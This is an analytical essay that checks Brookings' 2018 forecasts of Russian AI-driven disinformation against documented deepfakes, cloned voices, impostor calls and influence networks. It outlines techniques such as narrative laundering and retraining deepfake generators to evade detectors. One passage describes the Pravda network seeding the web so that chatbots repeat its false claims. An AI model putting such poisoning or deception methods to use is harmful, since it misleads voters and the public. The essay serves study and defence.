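# Brookings' 2018 forecasts of AI-driven Russian disinformation, checked against events

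## What the Brookings authors predicted in 2018

In 2018 Alina Polyakova, a specialist on Russia and Europe at the Brookings Institution in Washington, published three papers, two with co-authors, on how Russia would use artificial intelligence (AI) in disinformation. Disinformation is false or misleading information spread on purpose to influence politics or society. The authors expected cheap AI tools to make it more convincing, more personal and much harder to detect. They worried most about deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

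The papers came after Russia's influence operation against the 2016 US presidential election. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort by a state or its proxies to shape opinion or politics abroad. In 2016, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media, while hackers with ties to Russian intelligence broke into the Democratic Party's email. Polyakova's first co-author, Spencer Boyer, was the US government's national intelligence officer for Europe from 2014 to 2017. Her second, Chris Meserole, was a Brookings colleague.

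### The March paper and the May article

In *The Future of Political Warfare*, published in March 2018, Polyakova and Boyer treated the methods of 2016 as already out of date. Social media companies could still find automated accounts, or bots, at that time because the accounts became active together, repeated themselves and posted faster than any person could. Polyakova and Boyer expected AI to remove these signs and to let accounts hold a sensible conversation, draw on what users had revealed about themselves and predict how they would feel about a message. Facebook had introduced emotional reactions to posts in 2016, which gave outsiders a record of what made people angry or happy. Polyakova and Boyer suggested that an operator could use such data to send young unemployed white men in Germany stories about Syrian refugees harassing German women.

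Polyakova and Boyer predicted that deepfakes would soon make Russian disinformation harder to expose. Russia already spread falsehoods quickly and repeatedly from many sources at once, but fact-checkers could cope because doctored photographs and mislabelled videos are fairly easy to expose. In their scenario, thousands of false accounts would spread a fake video of a leader insulting the public, and targeted advertisements would show it to the people most likely to take offence. The next fake would already be spreading by the time officials responded.

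The authors wrote that Russia's tools would become "more advanced and difficult to detect" in "the three-to-five year term", and later added that this horizon "may be too generous". Counted from March 2018, the forecast window is March 2021 to March 2023. They gave a shorter and vaguer time frame, "the very near term", for their forecast about whether anyone could still tell real video from fake. They also called a crippling attack on Western infrastructure inevitable, but that forecast concerns hacking and does not depend on AI.

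Much of Polyakova and Boyer's argument about deepfakes came from two law professors, Chesney and Citron. *Deepfakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018), published in February, a few weeks before the March paper, defined the term in words that Polyakova and Boyer quoted. Chesney and Citron also imagined a faked recording of a candidate on the eve of an election, and expected foreign intelligence agencies to try such things. They cited the forensics researcher Hany Farid, who thought conclusive detection was decades away. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018), a fuller statement published in July, described the fakes as increasingly resistant to detection. *Disinformation on Steroids*, which they wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, explained their idea of the liar's dividend, which is that once people know convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more easily dismiss genuine evidence as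 fake. Polyakova and Boyer came close to this idea when they warned that confidence in the media could fall if viewers stopped trusting their eyes and ears.

The second text, by Meserole and Polyakova, appeared in *Foreign Policy* on 25 May as "Disinformation Wars". Brookings titled its copy *The West is ill-prepared for the wave of "deep fakes"*. The article gave a technical reason why software would struggle to catch deepfakes. Many fakes came from a generative adversarial network, which pairs two programs. A generator produces fakes, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real examples. Each improves in response to the other, so a finished generator has in effect been trained to evade a detector. The argument has a gap, because the discriminator is only one detector and a separate program may detect flaws that the discriminator did not learn to find.

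Meserole and Polyakova also warned that governments may have nobody to ask to remove a post from a decentralised application, a danger the other two papers leave out. These applications run across many users' computers, with no single company in control, whereas a government can appeal to Twitter to take down a tweet. The authors' examples included IPFS, a file-sharing system with no method for deleting what users add. Their forecast was conditional on people moving to such services, which they described as still a niche.

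### The argument of "Weapons of the Weak"

Polyakova wrote the third text, *Weapons of the Weak*, alone, and Brookings published it on 15 November. It covers what she called AI-driven asymmetric warfare, meaning a weaker state's use of AI in disinformation and related non-military attacks on stronger ones.

Polyakova begins with Russia's lack of money for AI. Vladimir Putin had told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia produced less than 2 percent of world economic output. She cited an estimate that its government spent about $12.5 million a year on AI research. The US Defense Department alone spent $7.4 billion a year on unclassified research in AI and related fields, and China planned to invest $150 billion by 2030. Russia was unlikely to catch up because of sanctions, emigration and a shrinking population.

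Polyakova saw Russia concentrating its limited money on selected weapons, where it still hoped for an edge, and on cheap, effective attacks. The 2016 operation, which she estimated cost about four million dollars, had used the same advertising tools as any company. Russian military thinkers had also come to treat information as central to conflict, and they could build on a long tradition of deception, *maskirovka*. She concluded that Russia would step up AI-enabled information warfare "in the near term" by adapting commercial products, since it could not afford to invent its own.

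This is a good argument about motive but a weaker one about the choice of tool, because if memes and ordinary advertisements already worked at that price, Russia had little reason to pay for anything more elaborate. Polyakova answered that AI tools were becoming cheap and easy to use, which would make them increasingly appealing to poorer actors.

She then described three threats, the first of which was synthetic media. Most Russian disinformation had been static (text, memes and graphics), and she predicted that AI would make it dynamic (audio and video). Audio and video spread easily by phone and reach people who cannot read. She gave the example of India, where false videos on WhatsApp had incited riots and murders. She expected that exposing a fake, or establishing who was behind it, would cost far more than producing it.

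The second threat came from affective computing, which builds systems that recognise, imitate or respond to human emotion. Chinese researchers had built an "emotional chatting machine" in 2017 with data from the social network Weibo. Polyakova cited evidence that people will form relationships with such programs and confide in them at length. An adversary could therefore use one to target an intelligence officer or a politician, exploit that person's vices and habits, and obtain secrets without hacking anything.

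The third threat was precision propaganda, meaning political messages that an operator aims at narrow audiences with commercial data and advertising tools. The term comes from *#DigitalDeceit* (Ghosh and Scott, 2018), a study for the think tank New America. Dipayan Ghosh had worked on privacy policy at Facebook, and Ben Scott had advised the State Department on technology. They traced how companies collect data on behaviour, sort people into responsive groups, buy advertisements and manipulate search results. They mainly argued that platforms earn more when any campaign holds attention, whether it advertises products or spreads lies. Polyakova took from them the scenario of an operation that tracks political attitudes in every US congressional district and then discourages voting in the most vulnerable ones. As far as anyone knew, Russia had used only the most basic of these tools.

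Her most dramatic prediction depends on all three threats together. She wrote that the line between fact and fiction would disappear once accounts that seemed human sent emotionally manipulative deepfakes to precisely targeted audiences.

### Eight claims and how to judge them

The three texts yield eight claims that someone can compare with events. The authors did not state them all with the same confidence.

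| Claim | Source | Wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Russia borrows AI tools and does not invent them | Polyakova, November | "will continue to co-opt existing commercially available technologies" | "will" |
| 2. Russian disinformation moves from static to dynamic | Polyakova, November | "advances in learning AI will turn disinformation dynamic" | "will" |
| 3. Fakes escape detection and real-time debunking | All three texts; wording from Polyakova, November | "difficult if not impossible to do so in real time" | "will" in November; "will" and "may" in March |
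| 4. Emotionally responsive chatbots manipulate people and draw secrets from officials | Polyakova, November | "will make it easier to manipulate human emotions and extract sensitive information" | "will" for the ability, "could" for use against officials |
| 5. Precise targeting changes votes | Polyakova, November, after Ghosh and Scott | "would likely have significant impact on voting behavior" | "would likely", of an imagined campaign |
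| 6. Truth and falsehood become indistinguishable | Polyakova, November | "the line between fact and fiction will cease to exist" | "will", once the three threats combine |
| 7. The United States and Europe are unprepared | Polyakova, November; also Meserole and Polyakova, May | "ill-equipped to respond to AI-driven asymmetric warfare" | "are", a statement about 2018 |
| 8. Decentralised applications make removal nearly impossible | Meserole and Polyakova, May | "it can be nearly impossible to take down" | "can", with "if and when" people move there |

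Only the March paper gives a number of years, three to five. Polyakova and Boyer applied it to tools that become harder to detect, so it fits claim 3 best. They also applied it to the other emerging threats in their paper, including emotion-predicting bots and personally targeted messages, so it covers early versions of claims 4 and 5. The November versions, in which chatbots extract secrets and targeting moves votes, are dated only "near term", and the remaining claims have no number of years. Polyakova and Boyer thought three to five years might be too long, so an early fulfilment would not count against them, but a development that came only after March 2023 would.

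Several of the claims are loose enough to fit almost any outcome, so the standard for each needs fixing before the evidence comes in.

| Claim | Right if | Partly right if | Wrong if | Untestable if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russian operations run mainly on AI tools that others built | Russia also develops important tools of its own | Russia mainly uses its own inventions | Investigators cannot identify the tools |
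| 2 | AI-made audio and video become the usual form | They become regular, but text and images still dominate | They stay rare | Nobody counts by format |
| 3 | Detection usually fails and corrections come too late | Only one of these happens | Detection and quick correction usually work | The fakes in question never come to light |
| 4 | Experiments show manipulation, and a known case shows an official giving up secrets | Only one of these exists | Good experiments find no effect and no case emerges | Evidence of espionage stays secret |
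| 5 | A real operation measurably changes turnout or votes | Targeted messages shift opinions in experiments only | Targeting adds nothing to an ordinary message | Nobody can separate the operation from other influences |
| 6 | The three threats combine and people can no longer tell true from false | They combine and people become measurably worse at it | They combine and people still manage | The three threats never combine |
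| 7 | Governments lack the laws, staff and tools to respond | They have some, with serious gaps | They respond quickly and effectively | No serious attack puts them to the test |
| 8 | Users move to these services and removal fails there | Removal fails, but few people use them | Users move and removal works | No operation makes use of them |

An incident counts as Russian only if a government, company or research group attributes it to Russia with a stated degree of confidence. Checking claim 2 requires counts of incidents as well as individual cases. One source is the European Union's diplomatic service, which counts recorded cases of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI incidents). Claim 3 is hard to check because a fake that fools everyone is never recorded as a fake, so the known cases make detection look better than it is.

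### A narrower forecast from 2020

Polyakova and Boyer cited an earlier primer by Tim Hwang when they warned that people would soon lose the ability to spot fakes. In May 2020, his primer *Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020) argued that the threat was real but "somewhat narrower" than people often suggested. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga published it with a note that it does not represent NATO's views. Hwang directed a Harvard and MIT programme on the ethics of AI and had earlier worked on AI policy at Google.

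Part of Hwang's argument was that a good deepfake took data, expertise and specialised processors costing several thousand dollars each, while a crude edit took almost nothing. A slowed-down video could make Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, look drunk. Someone had also passed off a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman as a picture of Ilhan Omar, a congresswoman born in 1982. Such "cheapfakes" spread well because people share what fits their beliefs and their group, largely regardless of how realistic it is. But Hwang expected costs to fall, and he was surprised that disinformation campaigns had not used deepfakes more.

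Hwang also disagreed about detection. Detectors learn from examples, and a popular app leaves thousands of them online, so fakes made with the most widely available methods would be the easiest to catch. Detectors do badly on fakes made with methods they have not seen before. Hwang concluded that the main danger was a few fakes from well-resourced actors, who could build their own model and hold back the result until a critical moment. Overall, he expected a long stalemate between detection and creation.

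If Hwang was right, claim 1 of the Brookings predictions weakens claim 3. If Russia borrowed commercial tools, as claim 1 predicts, it would produce the kind of deepfake that software detects most easily. To escape detection reliably, Russia would have to build its own models. Polyakova thought it was too poor to build cutting-edge ones, but Hwang thought states could easily afford the cost and named the campaigns of 2016 as the type that could. A deepfake made with a borrowed tool could still do harm if it spread faster than anyone checked it, so Hwang's argument weakens the second half of claim 3, on real-time debunking, less than the first.

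### What the authors said later

Polyakova repeated the warning in an interview in the winter of 2018–19, shortly before Ukraine's presidential election. Barker, in *At the tip of the iceberg with regard to disinformation*, suggested to her that Russia would be an early adopter of deepfakes but probably not their developer, which is close to her claim 1. Polyakova described how troops in the Baltic states might receive a voicemail, or a video by email, in which their commanding officer appeared to pass on false information. Checking it would take time, and the confusion could disrupt an operation in the meantime. This scenario requires less of the technology than claim 3 does, since the fake has to be convincing only briefly.

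Elsewhere in the interview, she went further and said fakes already looked so real that "we can't detect" them. Her evidence was a demonstration from her talks, in which she showed four fake videos of Barack Obama and asked which was real. The demonstration was vivid but a poor test, because the question led the audience to expect a real video.

Polyakova's wording was more cautious by July 2019, when she told a House subcommittee that deepfakes "could drive the next great leap in AI-driven disinformation" (Polyakova, 2019, *United States Efforts to Counter Russian Disinformation and Malign Influence*). She said operators were already relying less on simple bots and more on impersonating domestic groups or amplifying real citizens' posts. These tactics didn't need AI, and they made foreign material hard to separate from local argument.

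In January 2023, two months before the forecast window closed, Meserole and three co-authors published the Brookings report *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023). They called the 2022 deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, a turning point. They listed false orders to soldiers among the likely uses of deepfakes, much as Polyakova had in her Baltic scenario. They estimated that someone with a reasonable background in machine learning could produce deepfake videos at scale on equipment that might cost no more than $10,000. But they expected deepfakes to fail often, and to have limited effects even when people believed them.

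The same report is milder about detection than the 2018 texts. Byman and colleagues wrote that some methods worked well and that researchers could still train software to recognise fakes. They doubted that this would last, because when a new detector comes out, the makers of deepfakes can use it as the discriminator and retrain the generator until its fakes get past. This explanation also fills the gap in the May 2018 argument. They wrote that detection might become impossible, or too slow to use at scale, but only in the long term.

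## Documented deepfakes and AI-assisted operations linked to Russia

No Russian deepfake of any consequence appeared in the US presidential election of November 2020, the first after the Brookings papers, though US officials and researchers had widely feared deepfakes. The known Russian use of AI was modest. In September 2020 Facebook removed a small network of accounts that it linked to people formerly active in the Internet Research Agency. Its operators ran a website called Peace Data, whose fictitious editors had AI-generated portraits. Freelance journalists wrote articles for the site without knowing who was behind it. This was still static disinformation in Polyakova's terms.

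### Two impostors mistaken for deepfakes

In April 2021, soon after the forecast window opened, members of parliament from Britain and the three Baltic states reported video calls with a man who claimed to be Leonid Volkov, chief of staff to the imprisoned Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The Latvian broadcaster LTV fell for the same hoax and on 21 April aired an interview in which the false Volkov announced that a YouTube star would manage Navalny's campaign. LTV retracted the interview within hours, according to Meduza's *Hello, this is Leonid Volkov* (2021). The article attributed the hoax to deepfake technology and named two well-known Russian pranksters, Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, as the likely culprits.

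The pranksters told The Verge that they had used make-up and obscure camera angles, not a deepfake (*‘Deepfake’ that supposedly fooled European politicians was just a look-alike, say pranksters*, 2021). Pranksters are not reliable witnesses, but the deepfake explanation came from the politicians they had fooled, who would have found it less embarrassing than being deceived by a look-alike.

In June 2022, someone posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, called the mayors of Berlin, Vienna, Warsaw and other cities. A spokesperson for Berlin's mayor, Franziska Giffey, told DW that the first 15 minutes of her call were unremarkable. Giffey became suspicious when the caller asked her to send young Ukrainian men back to the war. Berlin's government announced that the call was apparently a deepfake. The journalist Daniel Laufer then found that images from the call matched genuine footage of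 Klitschko, down to the facial expressions and the background. Laufer suggested that someone had cut up the old recording and reassembled it during the call, and Florian Gallwitz, a professor of computer science, gave a similar explanation, Fortune (2022) reported. Two Russian comedians claimed responsibility, according to Human Rights Watch (2022).

In both hoaxes, an impostor got officials talking, which is part of what Polyakova feared from AI, but apparently by using old methods. The hoaxes also show that a news report of a Russian deepfake from these years is weak evidence until someone has examined the recording.

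### The Zelensky surrender video

On 2 March 2022, within a week of Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian government warned that Russia might use a deepfake to claim that Volodymyr Zelensky had surrendered. Such a deepfake appeared two weeks later, and The Quint's *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering* noted the earlier warning.

On 16 March hackers broke into a news broadcast on the television channel Ukraine 24. They changed the ticker to show messages in Zelensky's name, which urged Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claimed that he had fled Kyiv. A video about a minute long, in which he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms, was posted on the website of Segodnya, a Ukrainian tabloid. *Russian War Report* (2022), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), traced the video to a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel,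 which shared the file when it was only two hours old. Users of VKontakte, a Russian social network, then spread the surrender messages.

Zelensky filmed a reply to the deepfake, calling its messages a childish provocation. Ukrainians ridiculed the fake's poor picture and sound. It showed his head crudely placed on a pale, motionless body. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the video the day it appeared and alerted other platforms, according to The Independent's *Facebook removes ‘deepfake’ video of Ukrainian president*.

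Russia was probably behind the video, but this is not confirmed. Segodnya blamed "enemy hackers", and the video's content and the channels that carried it point towards Russia. However, NPR (2022) reported at the time that it was not clear who had made the video.

The fake Zelensky video resembles Polyakova's Baltic scenario of false orders to troops, and it came four years after the March 2018 paper. But she imagined a private message, while this fake appeared in public, where Zelensky could answer it immediately and the audience had already been warned. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, told Fortune (2022) that the video failed because it was unconvincing and Zelensky could reply fast. He added that nobody should expect later attempts to be so badly made. The case supports the prediction that someone would try such a fake within the forecast period, but it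 counts against the prediction that detection and debunking would fail.

### Voices, websites and hired actors in 2023 and 2024

In the summer of 2023, a feature-length fake documentary attacking the leaders of the International Olympic Committee appeared on Telegram, with a narrator who sounded like Tom Cruise. Microsoft reported in June 2024 that the voice was AI-generated and attributed the film to a Russian group it calls Storm-1679. Other researchers call the group's work Operation Overload or Matryoshka.

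Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. The party lost, and commentators around the world treated the recording as a warning. But a year later nobody had publicly established who made it, so it cannot count as a Russian case. The party's defeat also doesn't show that the recording changed the result.

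In December 2023, Linvill and Warren, two professors at Clemson University, described a different operation, which Microsoft later named Storm-1516. Their paper, *Infektion's Evolution*, called the method narrative laundering. The operators place an invented story on an obscure account or website, then use friendly or paid outlets and influencers to repeat it until ordinary users pass it on without knowing its origin. The Soviet Union used the same technique more slowly and at greater cost.

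AI first made a clear difference in written propaganda. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that covered a wider range of topics after it adopted generative AI. Its operators sometimes published their instructions to the software by mistake. One was to keep "a cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians", according to ScienceBlog's *AI supercharges Russian propaganda machine without losing its punch*. The same network spread a false story that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people reshared it, including members of the US Congress.

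Similar mistakes exposed CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that used AI to rewrite articles and credited them to invented journalists. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) found a headline that began "Sure, here's a short title for the body of the article". One of the sites, the London Crier, claimed that Zelensky had bought King Charles's house at Highgrove for $20 million. The Russian embassy in South Africa reposted the story, fact-checkers debunked it, and the domain registrar suspended the site's address. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, and the New York Times identified the man running such sites as John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who lives in Moscow. Dougan denies working for the Russian government. According to Michigan Public (2024), the Washington Post reported on documents obtained by a European intelligence agency that show him working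 directly with Russian military intelligence.

The most firmly attributed operation of the period used bots. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 accounts on X, formerly Twitter. The accounts' operators had used AI-assisted software called Meliorator to invent people, many of them supposedly American. The department traced the project to a manager at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and an officer of Russia's security service, the FSB. X suspended the accounts. They were an early version of the more human-seeming bots that Polyakova and Boyer had predicted. The operation was exposed sixteen months after the forecast window closed, but US and allied agencies said RT had access to the software as early as 2022, which would put the tool inside the window.

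Most of the best-known Russian fakes of the 2024 US presidential campaign were videos, though much of the footage needed only a camera and a few actors, not AI. Storm-1516 created a website for a nonexistent San Francisco television station and used it to publish a staged video accusing Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run in 2011. Salon (2024) reported that Microsoft attributed a group of false Harris videos to Storm-1516 and Storm-1679. Another Storm-1516 video purported to show someone tearing up ballots for Donald Trump. Clemson researchers writing in Lawfare analysed one more, in which masked men in uniforms performed with a mannequin. The video showed no insignia or landmarks, which left investigators little to trace.

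Matryoshka relied on AI more heavily. It put AI voice-overs on videos carrying the logos of real news organisations, according to the security company Recorded Future (2024). On 4 and 5 November 2024, the day before the US election and election day itself, its videos claimed widespread voter fraud. One included a fake recording, possibly AI-generated, of the FBI's director saying that the bureau was overwhelmed, according to DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024). PolitiFact reported that US intelligence and security agencies had issued a joint statement before the vote saying that actors linked to Russia were "manufacturing videos". A similar method appeared earlier that year in a fake France 24 bulletin, which claimed that President Emmanuel Macron had cancelled a trip to Ukraine because of a Ukrainian assassination plot. The channel told fact-checkers that the footage of its newsreader was a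 deepfake first shared by Russian propaganda sites, according to AAP's *Deepfake TV report fabricates assassination plot*.

### The call to Senator Cardin

In September 2024 someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister, arranged a Zoom call with Ben Cardin, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Cardin had met Kuleba before, and the man on the screen looked and sounded like him. Cardin became suspicious when the caller pressed him to say whether he supported long-range missile strikes on Russian territory, and added, "I need to know your answer." Cardin ended the call and alerted the authorities. The Senate's security office told staff that the attempt stood out for its "technical sophistication and believability", according to KSTP's *Sophistication of AI-backed operation targeting senator points to future of deepfake schemes*.

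The call was not publicly attributed to anyone. Punchbowl News reported that the FBI investigated, and FOX 5 DC's *Maryland Sen. Cardin targeted in deepfake Zoom call* reported that intelligence sources suspected Russia, China or Iran. The questions suit a Russian interest, but other governments or a prankster would also have wanted to hear the answers.

This is the closest known case to claim 4, on chatbots that draw secrets from officials. But the caller impersonated someone Cardin trusted and made no visible attempt to exploit his feelings or habits over time, and there is no sign that Cardin revealed a secret. The case is stronger evidence on claim 3, because the picture and voice were convincing. Only the conversation raised suspicion, so a more patient caller might have kept up the deception for longer.

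### Cloned voices, swapped faces and text for chatbots since 2025

After cloning celebrities, Matryoshka also cloned people whom hardly anyone would recognise. Before Poland's presidential election in May 2025, a video campaign used the cloned voice of an emergency call handler from Preston in England to spread fear among voters. The handler learned of it from the BBC's Olga Robinson, whose findings appeared in *British 999 call handler's voice cloned by Russian network using AI*. Alan Read, a professor at King's College London, learned that he had been cloned when an obscure account tagged him in a video. Mosolova's *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* describes how someone took a genuine clip from the college and replaced the sound with a synthetic voice, nearly identical to Read's, that ranted against Macron. Such fakes exploit the authority of an emergency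 service or a university, and viewers have few other recordings of the speaker to compare them with.

In autumn 2025, AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers weeping or surrendering circulated on social media, some with the watermark of OpenAI's video generator, Sora. The videos fit Russia's account of the war, but that alone does not establish Russian involvement, and journalists struggled to trace who made them.

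Storm-1516 spread fabricated accusations against Green politicians before Germany's federal election in February 2025. That December, the German government publicly blamed Russia and summoned its ambassador. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reported that the group's targets in 2026 included Péter Magyar, the leading challenger in Hungary's April election. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, linked the group to Russian military intelligence and to former staff of the Internet Research Agency. It also reported that US Vice President JD Vance had repeated one of the group's stories. The Insider described Matryoshka's short vertical videos in a report on Armenia in spring 2026.

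The Pravda network, a Russian group of websites with few human readers, published millions of articles a year. Researchers suspected that its operators were writing for the AI systems that collect text from the web. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A later academic test, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, found false claims in only 5 percent of answers, mostly on subjects with little other coverage online. Brookings' 2018 forecasts included chatbots operated by Russia, but not Russian attempts to influence chatbots operated by others.

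Russia-linked operations combined AI with the older techniques most clearly around the US midterm elections of November 2026. From early September, Matryoshka posted deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urging Americans not to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026). On 20 October, a day after early voting opened in Texas, two videos on X falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual assault. The videos impersonated a real former student, who denied the allegations and called them fake, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026).

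NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traced how the story spread. An account created the month before posted the videos, and 15 suspected bots immediately shared them. About 12 hours later, three large accounts that had previously carried Storm-1516 stories posted one of the videos again. It had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts. The research company Graphika judged that the videos were probably AI-made. Darren Linvill of Clemson said that Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to give them someone else's face. The operation was therefore still using actors, as it had in 2024, but could now make them look like a particular person.

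Several research groups attributed the Talarico videos to Storm-1516 within days. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats, described a classified report on Russian activity, and the New York Times had reported in September on intelligence assessments that the Kremlin had authorised a campaign, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). But the journalist Zev Shalev found no public statement naming Russia from the intelligence director, the FBI or the cybersecurity agency by the eve of the vote (Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*).

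In these cases, the shift from static to dynamic content came after the forecast window. They include only one prominent video from before March 2023, and it was crude. From 2024, the two best-documented Russian networks worked mainly in video, using AI first for voices and later for faces, while CopyCop and Pravda increased their output of text.

### Reach, and the cases that come to light

View counts can be a poor measure of an operation's reach. Meduza, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that Matryoshka's posts could gain 200,000 views in their first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts, because fake engagement had inflated the figures. On Bluesky, a smaller network, the posts averaged fewer than one like each, according to an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study summarised by Odessa Journal. *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID*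 (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025) described an analysis of 135 of the operation's posts, of which 134 more or less failed. The exception, a false video about the US foreign aid agency, spread widely because Elon Musk reposted it.

Storm-1516 has been more successful. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) traced 11 of its stories from July 2023 to December 2024 claiming that Zelensky and his wife had made luxury purchases. The stories contained words such as "Bugatti" that almost nobody had previously used about the couple, so the researchers could count posts with those words before and after each release. Such posts rose from under 0.1 percent of all discussion of the couple on X to an average of 7.5 percent in the first week, then fell to about 1 percent in the second.

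That count includes people who were debunking the story. For a stricter measure, the researchers had a language model classify 40,000 posts and exclude fact-checks. The share that accused Zelensky of corruption, or implied it, rose from 10 to about 17 percent in the week of a release. The model agreed with human coders on only 73 percent of a test sample, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. Linvill argued in an interview with Tech Policy Press (Jackson and Hendrix 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*) that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, since politicians may mistake what people discuss for what they believe. The study did not compare stories that used AI with stories that did not, so the attention it measured reflects the whole campaign, including paid influencers.

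Exposed operations are also a biased sample. Researchers recognise Storm-1516 partly by recurring features, such as the same influencers and the same kinds of staged confession, so an operation that used different methods would be harder to connect to Russia. Matryoshka, by contrast, emails its fakes to newsrooms and fact-checkers, as Recorded Future found, so it probably appears in the record far more often than an equally active operation that avoids them.

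## How common AI content became, and how governments responded

Individual cases cannot show how often Russian operators use AI, but an annual count by the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), gives some idea. In March 2026, the service reported 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) worldwide for 2025 (EEAS 2026). It attributed 29 percent of them, about 157, to Russia and 6 percent to China. It did not attribute the other 65 percent, although it saw signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

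### When AI became routine

EEAS found AI in 147 of the 540 incidents, or 27 percent. That was about 259 percent more than the 41 cases it counted in 2024. The larger sample explains little of the increase, since the previous annual report covered 505 incidents, of which about 8 percent involved AI. EEAS concluded that AI text, audio and video had moved from experimental to routine use. Based on its figures, this change came in 2025, about two years after the forecast window closed.

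The 147 incidents include Chinese and unattributed ones, so they do not measure Russia's use of AI. At the average rate, about 43 of Russia's 157 incidents would have involved AI, but Russian operators may have used it more or less often. EEAS also calls its data a selective sample and does not claim that they represent all such activity. Its analysts do not cover every region or language, and they may have become better at noticing AI from one year to the next.

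An incident is also a broad unit, since EEAS recorded about 43,000 posts, videos and other items in the 540 incidents, or roughly 80 per incident. Its AI category covers machine-written articles, translation, images, cloned voices, video and automated accounts, so an incident could qualify without any deepfake. The 27 percent figure therefore does not show whether claim 2, which is about audio and video, was right. Nearly three in four incidents involved no known AI, although Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, wrote in the foreword that AI-generated videos and images "have become the new norm".

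### Why earlier assessments found less

Assessments of the 2024 elections were much less alarming. In December 2024, Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around the year's major votes. US intelligence officials said in September 2024 that AI had sped up foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. They also said Russia had produced more AI content about the US election than any other foreign actor.

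Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 election deepfakes for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that the makers of the other half could have produced something similar without AI at little cost. As late as June 2025, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) wrote that the practical relevance of deepfakes "remains limited" because realistic audio and video cost more than text and are harder to spread. PISM's *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI* (2025) cited 2024 research that found deepfakes in election campaigns were mostly memes.

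The sources disagree partly because they cover different periods. Meta, the intelligence officials and the Princeton researchers all described 2024, when EEAS itself found AI in only about 8 percent of incidents. PISM wrote midway through the year the EEAS figure more than tripled, and it relied partly on older research.

The denominators also differ. Meta compared AI content with everything that fact-checkers had rated, including rumours that ordinary users spread without a foreign state's involvement. EEAS counted only suspected foreign operations, and could classify an operation as using AI because of a single AI item among dozens. This alone could explain the gap between 8 percent and less than 1 percent.

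Different definitions explain the rest of the discrepancy. PISM's doubts and the Princeton review concerned deepfakes, whereas EEAS counted any use of AI. EEAS would therefore count a Russian website that used a chatbot to rewrite news articles, even though no deepfake was involved. PISM also described AI as already widely used to produce text and manage false accounts, so it agrees with EEAS more than its comments on deepfakes suggest. Nobody has counted the same material both ways, so it is unknown exactly how much each factor contributes to the discrepancy.

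The later EEAS report is consistent with the earlier view that AI content had little effect. EEAS wrote that much of the AI material of 2025 was poor, that operators put quantity before quality and that few real users engaged with it. It also said that average viewers could easily recognise the AI videos of Storm-1516 and Operation Overload (Matryoshka) as inauthentic, but cited no viewer tests to support this. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it called AI impersonations increasingly credible.

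### Where the tools came from

*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) largely supports claim 1, on borrowed tools. It was written for Hybrid CoE, a centre in Helsinki that advises 35 European and North American states on hybrid threats. It reports that Russia-linked actors used tools from the open market and could not devote significant resources to building their own. Russia depends on foreign chips and has few specialists and little venture funding, and sanctions make each of these problems worse. Hanhijärvi cites Polyakova's 2018 paper only on Russian data-retention law, so the support for claim 1 does not rely on that paper.

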